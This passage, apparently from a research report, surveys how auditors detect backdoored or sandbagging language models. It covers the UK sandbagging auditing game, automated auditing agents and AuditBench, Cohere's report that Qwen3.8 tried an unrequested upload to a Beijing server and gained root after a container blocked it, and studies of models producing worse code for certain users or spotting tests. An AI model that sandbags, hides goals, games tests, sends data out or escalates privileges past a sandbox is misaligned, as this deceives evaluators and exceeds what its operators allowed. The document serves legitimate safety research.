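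The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder trial that included clean models, with colleagues from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which tested whether auditors could spot models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Sandbagging could let a model with a dangerous skill pass a safety evaluation it should fail.

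The red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. Cedar did badly on a wide range of tasks unless a secret string of tokens came first. This reverses the usual backdoor, because the trigger turns the bad behaviour off. Oak did badly only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces. It did better with two.

The other three models were clean, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to mislead the auditors. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that only made it look larger.

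The blue team had three or four people, the weights of all five models and the transcripts of their evaluations. They also had an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B as a trusted reference, but they could not try to work out which public models the suspects came from. They spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, when they could not train the models, and 80 on the second, when they could. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

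| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average. After the first phase, the team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues note that the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required it to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to a sandbagging model and at most 50% to a clean one.

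In the first phase, the team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Reading transcripts failed with Cedar because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The prompts were meant to reveal hidden ability by raising a model's scores, but they often raised the scores of clean models just as much, and even irrelevant prompts could do so.

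The team's expectations strongly affected how it judged Yew. Yew was essentially the same model as the trusted reference, but the team expected a larger model to be more capable and read Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

One of the team's tools did point to Cedar. Probes trained to detect deception gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tasks. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to change its verdict.

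In the second phase, the team fine-tuned a model on a single correct answer to an evaluation question and checked whether its scores jumped. Cedar's did, which exposed it. The team ran out of time before trying this on Yew, or on the hacking tasks where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers later tried it on Oak, its score rose by 35 percentage points, which they think would have convinced the team that Oak was sandbagging. However, training also raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points, so the team continued to suspect Baobab.

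This test works for sandbagging because the low scores are visible from the start, but a buyer looking for a dormant backdoor has no low score to raise. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging and consider it less reliable for detection.

The 240 person-hours come to 48 per model, excluding the time the team spent preparing its methods. An earlier practice game took 40 person-hours for five simpler models. In that game, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the three clean ones. The clean models had no misleading habits, and the model the team caught sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

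### Automated auditors

Human audits are hard to repeat because people who have learned what was planted can't audit the same model blind again. They also need experts, who are scarce and vary in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) proposes using auditing agents, which are language models that can question another model, run tools on it and decide what to try next. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like.

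Anthropic tested one such agent on the March 2025 game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that interpret its activations. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It usually failed because it settled on an early idea and stopped looking for alternatives. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

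These results may be too favourable, since Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent. Some of the agent's failures also differed from a person's, such as losing track of its findings during a long investigation. Its success rate therefore may not predict how well a human team would do with the same tools.

Two other agents did more limited jobs. One built a test for a behaviour from a description of it, and the test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. This could help a buyer with a specific worry, but not one who doesn't know what to look for. The other agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything troubling. These conversations revealed seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many possibly worrying transcripts to find them.

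For AuditBench, a larger test of the same idea, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing references about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some appear in almost any conversation, while others depend on the subject or the user.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 audits in total.

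With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The table shows what happened when it also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
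| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The second tool has the model write users' messages, the same method as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. It was especially useful for finding one behaviour that counts as a backdoor, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and tools that use the model's activations did not help. But when the model wrote users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to find the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

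### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

When the agent had to write the prompts for these tools itself, it did no better than with chat alone. It never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. When it could force the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. The helper solved this by producing many varied prompts and returning all the results. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an auditor achieves with it.

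Some tools made the auditor worse by distracting it. The conversation summaries came from an agent called Petri, which mostly tests high-stakes situations such as opportunities for sabotage. With these summaries, the auditor asked the model about a third as many questions of its own. It identified a model that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but identified a model that cared strongly about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it did not have, which the auditor then spent time investigating.

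An auditor can also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

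The British blue team had a similar experience with the probes that correctly pointed to Cedar. Buyers therefore cannot tell from a high detection score in a method's own test how much the method will improve an audit, because the auditor also has to choose the method, trust it and understand the result. Stronger agents may perform differently from Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

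### What weight access and training data add

In AuditBench, tools that need the weights helped only on the easiest models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The best tools overall did not use the activations.

A buyer may still need the weights. To have a model continue raw text or write the user's messages, an auditor must control the exact text that goes into it, including the markers that separate the speakers. Many online chat services don't allow this, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do it. TrojAI's detectors could not have run without the weights, and the British team needed them to train the suspect models.

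The effect of access to training data is harder to assess because few trials included it. Anthropic found that searching the training data and interpreting the activations were both key to winning the March 2025 game. A buyer of an open-weight model can normally interpret the activations but not search the training data. The AuditBench agent also lacked the training data, so its success rates are closer to what a buyer could expect.

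The way the red team trained the behaviour into a model often mattered more than the auditor's tools. AuditBench trained some models on 40,000 invented documents describing how the model behaved, and others on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with the same number of ordinary ones. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it good answers or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

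The average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Raw text completion with a helper, the best tool overall, found the behaviour in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned from documents, but a buyer who saw only that result would have far too much confidence in the tool.

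Reese and colleagues found a similar effect with probes in TrojAI's language models. The probes' best ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 when the training examples put the payload straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could appear anywhere after the trigger. An attacker can choose either placement, and a buyer has no way of knowing which one the attacker chose.

### What the success rates leave out

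The next table puts the language-model trials side by side:

| Trial | Auditor | Result | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Four human teams | Three teams found the goal | None |
| The same game | Automated agents | 13% alone, 42% combined | None |
| AuditBench | Automated agent | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | None |
| UK final game | One human team, 240 person-hours | 1 of 5 models right, then 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
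| TrojAI, April 2024 | Automatic detectors | Four teams separated all the models | Part of a 12-model test set |

In three of the five rows, every model had something planted in it. The auditors knew this, so they had a reason to keep looking and never had to decide whether a model was clean. The AuditBench agent had to give ten guesses regardless of what it found, so it would do the same for a clean model. A successful audit could include nine wrong guesses. The benchmark's judge knows the right answer and can pick it out, but a buyer would have to investigate all ten.

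The UK game is the only human trial here that measured false positives. The blue team accused all three clean models in the first phase and still suspected two of them in the second. Taylor and colleagues do not claim that this is a general rate, since they had one blue team and ten models across both games. They deliberately included the misleading habits so that the blue team could not win just by noticing that someone had fine-tuned a model. Released models also have unplanned quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues left those of Llama 3.3 in place and warn that their agents may report them instead of the planted behaviour.

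Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. In AuditBench, the UK games and TrojAI's language-model rounds, the red team added the behaviour by fine-tuning an existing model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, so a behaviour that developed more gradually in training could be harder to find. They tried to make detection harder by using several training methods and teaching the models not to confess. Anthropic accepts that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but argues that without them nobody could measure what an audit missed.

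The UK researchers respond differently to the criticism that their models are artificial. A model trained directly to sandbag never has to reason about it in writing, so an auditor cannot catch it by reading its reasoning. This may make it harder to detect than a model that started sandbagging by accident. But it fairly represents a malicious developer's attempt to fool evaluators, which is the case that worries a buyer of a foreign model. However, the researchers warn that real sandbagging may resist the one-example training that exposed Cedar.

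## What tests of released models have found

In the trials described so far, somebody knew what had been planted and could check the auditors' answers against it. Nobody outside the developer can do that for a publicly released model, and even the developer may not know about a backdoor if an outsider poisoned its data. A tester who finds strange behavior also has to explain it. Most published tests of released models were designed to measure something other than backdoors, and several of the best known came from companies that compete with the developers they tested or sell services to those developers' customers.

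### An upload nobody asked for

The most alarming case so far involves Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes it as an open-weight preview of the design for Alibaba's next generation of models. It has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active at a time.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published its test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on October 26, 2026, in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details. Cohere ran the model through a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job, and asked it to write a rule to detect malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Immediately afterward, it instead looked through a temporary folder,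 checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and read the machine's DNS settings, which tell a computer where to look up internet addresses. It then tried to upload a short test string to a storage area on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, the sealed environment where the model was running, had no internet connection. Cohere points out that on a developer's laptop the request would have reached the server. This matters to buyers because many of them download open-weight models to keep their data in-house, which works only if the model cannot send the data elsewhere.

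Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the model's actions, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere estimated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. That estimate uses the upper limit of the measured rate and holds only if the service's work resembles Cohere's tests. A model that answers customers' questions and has no access to a command line could not upload anything this way.

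A buyer would probably have missed the attempt. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 actions has about a 1% chance of including one, and by the 3/*n* rule it takes about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance. Cohere saw the attempt because it ran a great many tests and recorded what the model did on the machine. A buyer who checked only the final answers could have counted the episode as an ordinary failed task.

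Cohere has a commercial interest in the result because it sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI", and Qwen is a free alternative. It also used the post to ask governments whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers, according to The Indian Express. However, Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that it is "really hard to assign intention or motivation", and that Cohere's own models sometimes get creative about breaking out of their sandboxes.

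Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when the news broke and does not appear to have replied publicly since. In November it launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, which is not open-weight. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions that the model has upgraded security measures after a series of incidents with open-weight models, but does not connect those measures to Cohere's test.

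### What the follow-up tests measured

To find out what had set off the upload, Cohere gave the model the start of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. Constantin reports that in 23% to 36% of them the model used the address 169.254.169.254, where servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal credentials. But the address is common in documentation and sample code for cloud servers, so a model trained on a lot of such code might well supply it when asked to finish a network command.

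Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. An Alibaba file proxy was the most common of these hosts.

Much of the second increase comes from the first. A command that downloads and saves a file has to include the file's address, so adding the option makes an address far more likely whether or not the model has a backdoor. If both figures are shares of all completions, about one address in eight was on the watchlist before the change (0.5 out of 4) and one in four after it (23 out of 92). That share doubled, while the raw figure rose 46-fold. The option also applies to downloads, whereas the original incident was an upload.

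Critics quoted by The Indian Express made a broader objection. They said that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted. The two quantities are related as follows:

$$
P(\text{contact})=P(\text{command})\times P(\text{suspicious host}\mid\text{command})
$$

The first factor on the right is how often the model starts such a command by itself, and the second is how often it then chooses a suspicious host. Supplying the start of the command sets the first factor to 1. If the model started one unprompted in 1 of every 50,000 actions (a figure invented for this example) and then picked a watchlist host 23% of the time, it would contact such a host about once in 217,000 actions. A figure of 23% can therefore be compatible with a very rare event. The follow-up is still useful because it shows a buyer what the model is likely to do once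 a task calls for a network command.

Cohere also found that the model could persist after being blocked. In a separate test without a network, it tried to create a RAM disk (storage in the computer's memory) without administrator rights. When the container blocked this, the model used a Linux trick to become root, the administrator account, inside the test environment.

Outside researchers offered an innocent explanation. Developers train agents by having them complete thousands of practice tasks on simulated computers. If Alibaba's practice tasks routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model would have learned to save files there by default. Cohere had itself mentioned uncleaned data from training environments as a possible cause. The details fit this explanation reasonably well, since a test string is of no use to a spy, and programmers often check a connection by uploading one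 and confirming that it arrived.

When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw records of its tests and a script for repeating them. One researcher who analysed the records concluded that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to extract user data.

Check Point, a security company, published its own follow-up on October 29. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, writes that the company found varied destinations, and that its replays and the blocked upload are evidence on different questions. The variation counts against a deliberate channel, because stolen data is useful to an attacker only if it reaches a server the attacker controls. But it doesn't rule one out, since an attacker could hide one working address among many useless ones.

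The clean re-run is also evidence against a backdoor triggered by something in the prompt. The triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted worked almost every time, so a trigger that reliable in Cohere's prompt should have caused an upload in the second run too. A trigger could still be something outside the prompt, such as the date, or something the model wrote only in the first run.

A third possibility is that a trigger exists but Cohere's prompt did not contain it. A backdoored model can produce its payload without the trigger. At a high temperature, the date-triggered agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built produced their upload command in at least 2% of answers before the date arrived. Qwen's rate was much lower, but nobody knows how low such a rate can be.

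A leaked payload would help a tester, because searches such as the one by Qin and colleagues require the tester to know the payload in advance. The tester could then search for whatever makes Qwen upload a file every time, but the model is much larger than those on which researchers have tried such searches.

### Code that gets worse for certain users

Cohere came across its result in a general security test. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton came closer to searching for a backdoor, because it chose plausible triggers in advance and checked whether they changed the model's work. Such a test could reveal a threat like the one Banerjee and Aarne imagine, a coding model that reacts to signs of an American government codebase.

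Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes more than 2,800 trials that Booz Allen ran in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American model. Booz Allen used both online services and copies on its own machines. The models wrote, checked and modified code for users who posed as developers for an American defence contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defence contractor. Some prompts concerned the US Navy or Taiwan's air defences. The models produced about 460,000 lines of code.

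One test asked each model to build an internal administration console, first for an unspecified user and then for a US government agency. Booz Allen also measured how often the models refused programming tasks that touched on subjects the Chinese government treats as off-limits:

| Model | Security flaws when the user was the US government | Refusals on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | About 130% more | 54% |
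| MiniMax M2.5 | More, but a smaller increase | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | More, but a smaller increase | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Lowest overall flaw score of the five | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer | 2% |

Booz Allen says this evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and it calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It attributes them to how the Chinese models are made, including training data subject to China's information controls and methods for steering the models' answers.

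Kimi's results do not fit that explanation well, although its developer, Moonshot, works under the same Chinese rules. Kimi refused four times as many sensitive tasks as DeepSeek, yet it had the lowest flaw score in the test, below even the American model. MiniMax refused the most tasks and had a smaller increase in flaws than Qwen3-Coder. If political training made code less secure for American users, the models with the most refusals should have the largest increases in flaws. The results give the explanation little support, though five models are too few to rule it out.

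The 130% increase in flaws could have other causes. A model may write a longer program for a government agency, with more user roles and records to manage, which creates more places for mistakes. A fair comparison would count flaws per line or per feature. Models may also associate government work with old software and copy its coding practices. Claude improved under the same persona, which suggests that the increase is not inevitable but does not identify its cause in Qwen.

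If divided equally, the 2,800 trials come to only 560 per model, and these are spread across several personas and kinds of task. A large increase can still be clear in a sample of this size, but the smaller increases for MiniMax and DeepSeek are harder to distinguish from chance. The published results cover only English prompts.

Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the US government, so it has an interest in further testing and in its report's conclusion. The report recommends that the government block Chinese models by default in its own systems and in critical infrastructure. All four Chinese models can be downloaded, so anyone could repeat the experiment on them.

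In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, published a similar test of DeepSeek-R1, an older model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused the results. It gave the model ordinary programming tasks and added details that were politically sensitive in China but irrelevant to the code. Without such details, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

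DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. It often planned the program in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike had bypassed the online service, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

The change in the quality of the code is modest compared with the rise from about 15% to about 88% that Microsoft's planted trigger caused in Phi-4-mini. The size of the change matters for testing because small effects need many more samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

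$$
n\approx\frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

programs with the suspected trigger and the same number without it. For a change from 19% to 27.2%, that is about 410 of each. For the planted backdoor it is about four, although the formula is only rough for such small samples. Testing twenty suspected triggers for an effect the size of CrowdStrike's would take more than 8,000 programs, and at a 5% false-alarm rate about one of the twenty would look guilty by chance.

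CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It hypothesised that the model had learned to treat certain words as negative when DeepSeek trained it to follow the Chinese government's line, and that this affected unrelated work. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on one kind of behaviour makes a model worse in areas that the training did not cover. No one outside DeepSeek, including CrowdStrike, has inspected the company's training data.

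If the hypothesis is right, the insecure code is an accidental result of training that has a trigger, and it happens to affect people the Chinese government dislikes. DeepSeek may still have intended the censorship. The practical result for a buyer in Tibet is the same whether or not the insecure code was deliberate, so a test like CrowdStrike's can justify rejecting a model without proving that it has a backdoor.

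Political behaviour can also disappear when a company builds a new model from a Chinese one. Semafor reported in July 2026 on a test by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a smaller model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. It then gave both models 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek refused many of the sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to the Chinese government, but the new model did not show this censorship. For example, when researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of them, while the distilled model described the evidence.

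CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It sells distilled models to financial firms, although it says these do not use Chinese models. The test looked for censorship on known topics, not for an unknown trigger, so it cannot show that distillation would remove a backdoor.

### What the US government has tested

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess the risks of foreign models, including possible backdoors. CAISI is part of NIST, which ran the TrojAI tests. CAISI's first major evaluation of Chinese models, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and did not test for backdoors.

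CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and American models for three kinds of weakness. In the first test, an outside attacker tried to divert an agent from its task with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In the second, CAISI made openly harmful requests using a common method for getting past refusals. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. In the third, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

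These findings are serious for a buyer, but an ordinary model with poor safety training would also fail the first two tests, and the third measured political slant on known subjects. In the hijacking test, the attacker supplies the malicious instruction from outside, whereas a developer or poisoner must plant a backdoor in the model in advance. A model could do very well on all three tests and still contain a backdoor. CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered abilities and censorship, so it also did not settle whether the model had hidden triggers.

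In its public evaluations of DeepSeek's models, CAISI did not examine the weights for backdoors or try to reconstruct a trigger, so a buyer cannot use the results to determine whether the models have backdoors. CAISI may have done work that it has not published, and it can test models that American developers have not released. It is not a neutral party in a comparison of American and Chinese products, because it is part of the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes American industry.

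### Models that recognise a test

All these results assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A backdoored model may not, since its trigger can be a date after the tests end. If a model can recognise when it is being tested, the trigger could also be the absence of any sign of a test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognize tests. Models judged whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was a test. These came from 61 sources, including both benchmarks and real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an ROC-AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. This is unhelpful for buyers because a dangerous payload is more likely to matter in an agent.

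The experiment asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so it did not measure whether they notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provide some evidence on this. The model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. When the company used its access to the weights to suppress the internal representations linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at spotting a test.

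A model can respond to a test without any general understanding of tests. The sandbagging model Oak responded to the indentation of a list alone. A malicious developer could similarly use any regular feature of public benchmarks as a cue for the model to behave well. Benchmarks such as the one Cohere used are widely available, so a developer can study them in advance.

Booz Allen's personas raise a related problem. Real government developers seldom tell a coding tool who they work for, though their employer would be evident from file names, comments and the surrounding code. A backdoor designed for real users might be triggered by these clues and not by a prompt stating that the user works for a US defence contractor. Buyers can reduce both problems by testing the model on copies of their own past work, with the same instructions and tools it will have once deployed.

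The Qwen incident happened during a test in a container with no internet access, and the model had inspected the machine's network settings before it tried the upload. A carefully designed backdoor would probably stay dormant under those conditions. This is further weak evidence that the incident was an accident, although it doesn't rule out a crude backdoor.

### Telling intent from accident

The evidence in the Qwen case consists of details that are each slightly more likely on one account than on the other. Bayes' rule shows how much such details can do:

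$$
\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid E)}{P(\text{accident}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{planted})}{P(E\mid\text{accident})}
$$

The last fraction is the strength of the evidence *E*. Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a strange behaviour was planted, then learns something three times as likely if the behaviour was planted as if it was accidental. The probability that it was planted rises to about 3%. For it to reach 50%, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely.

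The Beijing address, which attracted the most attention, is weak evidence by this standard. A spy working through Alibaba might use Alibaba's cloud, but so would an Alibaba engineer setting up ordinary practice tasks. The address also doesn't establish that Alibaba was involved, because cloud companies rent storage to the public.

More informative tests would look for differences between what an attacker would want and what training would leave behind by chance. The following table lists some that would suit a case like Qwen's. Even a suspicious result has an innocent explanation in each row:

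| Test | Result that would suggest a plan | Innocent explanation that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Leave realistic but fake passwords on the machine | The model uploads the passwords and ignores worthless files | It practised on security exercises that involve finding passwords |
| Let the upload reach a simulated server | The model goes on to send more valuable data | It is completing a routine it learned in training |
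| Change who appears to own the machine | Uploads happen only for certain organisations | Those organisations appeared in its practice tasks |
| Give other developers' models the same tasks | Only Qwen's models upload anything | The other developers used different training environments |
| Find out who rented the storage | The owner had no role in training the model | The model copied the address from public code |

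If Qwen uploaded files whenever one exact phrase appeared, and never otherwise, an accident would be harder to believe. It would still be possible, since Bullwinkel and colleagues created their 2023 trigger by accident. Qwen's statement that it would not use tools is also ambiguous evidence of concealment, because it could be a cover story or just a poor prediction of its next step.

Behaviour alone can therefore raise or lower suspicion, but establishing intent requires evidence from people and records. Alibaba could look up who opened the storage account named in the command, check whether its training systems ever wrote files there, and search its practice tasks for the same address. If thousands of tasks saved files to that address for ordinary reasons, that would nearly prove the command is an artefact of training. Outsiders would have to trust that the records were complete, but even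 a short technical reply from Alibaba would be more informative than sampling more completions.

Records could also show intent directly. It would be hard to explain away training examples that pair a particular kind of user with a stolen password, together with instructions from the person who ordered them. A former employee or an intelligence agency might reveal such records, but no public case against a major model has included any.

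Semafor wrote in July 2026 that solid evidence had never supported the fear of data-stealing backdoors in Chinese models. Cohere's discovery three months later did not change that, because Cohere leaves the question of intent open. The headline of Wes's November article still describes the backdoor as a hypothesis. The public record therefore contains no confirmed case of a developer secretly planting a harmful backdoor in a major released model.

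The lack of a confirmed case offers limited reassurance, because few people have tested models in a way that could reveal a well-hidden backdoor. Cohere, Booz Allen, CrowdStrike and CAISI all studied how models responded to inputs the testers had chosen, so they would have missed a backdoor with an obscure trigger. Triggers do get into released models. Gaperon's developers openly included harmless ones for research. The case of Pliny the Liberator and DeepSeek R1 suggests that an outsider can also give a major model a hidden way past its safety rules without the developer's help.

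## What an audit costs and why ground truth costs most

The developer's records could answer questions that remain after testing a finished model, but obtaining and checking those records costs far more than testing. Published studies mostly report effort in hours, so buyers have to work out the price themselves. The British blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models. Li and colleagues' full search took about 23 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) for a model with 600 million parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 is more than a thousand times that size.

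### A budget for testing one model

The budget below is an estimate based on assumed round-number prices, which a buyer should replace with real quotes. It covers an open-weight model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes, so the buyer rents a server with eight high-end GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour. Running the model costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. An expert costs $150 an hour.

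| Item | Assumed amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for an unknown trigger | Eight GPUs for a week | $4,000 |
| 300,000 agent actions | 20,000 tokens read and 500 written per action | $3,300 |
| Checking alarms from those actions | 5,190 alarms at five minutes each | $65,000 |
| Audit team | 240 person-hours | $36,000 |
| Total | | $108,000 |

The week allowed for the scan is a guess, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner only on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The figure of 300,000 actions comes from applying the 3/*n* rule to accidents as rare as Qwen's upload.

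Running the actions is cheap, but someone has to check what the model did. If the buyer's monitor is as good as the one Pallakonda and colleagues built, which wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate tool calls, a person would need more than 430 hours to check the alarms. With the researchers' simpler classifier, which wrongly flagged 16%, there would be 48,000 alarms, and checking them would cost $600,000.

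Labour accounts for 93% of the audit's cost. Tripling every computing price would add only about $15,000. Cheaper chips therefore won't lower the cost much unless they also reduce the need for human judgement.

The budget gives the team five times as long per model as the British team had, but it is not clear how much the extra time would help. The buyer could spend the full $108,000, find nothing and still not know whether the model has a backdoor with an obscure trigger.

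The total also leaves out the time needed to build a realistic test environment and any secure facility the work requires. A buyer who tests a model on secret code or customer records can't send the work to just any contractor.

### Paying again for every version

An audit's result applies only to the model file that was tested. Many buyers use a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. That copy can behave slightly differently from the original, and a fine-tune can behave very differently. If the developer releases four versions a year and the buyer uses each one in its original form, as a compressed copy and as a fine-tune, auditing all twelve in full would cost about $1.3 million a year. A sensible buyer would reuse the test environment and repeat only some of the expert work, but would have to decide which changes were too small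 to matter.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. This is less of a problem for a buyer who has downloaded the weights, because the file stays the same until the buyer replaces it, though the instructions and tools the buyer gives the model may still change.

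### What ground-truth verification would need

To establish how a developer made a model, an auditor needs the training code, its settings, the random numbers used in training, the logs, and the training data in the order the developer used it. The auditor also needs the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor can then load one checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the results match at every step from the random starting weights to the released file, the model was made from the recorded data, code and settings.

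Checking every step means repeating the training. A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations this takes is

$$
C\approx 6ND
$$

where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Alibaba reports training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. A model of R1's size trained on that much text would need about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the repeat takes about 6.3 million GPU-hours and costs $19 million at $3 an hour. With 5,000 GPUs, it would take more than seven weeks.

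DeepSeek's published figures lead to a similar estimate. The company reported that training DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, training on 36 trillion tokens would take about 6.8 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's figures exclude earlier research and experiments, which an auditor would not have to repeat.

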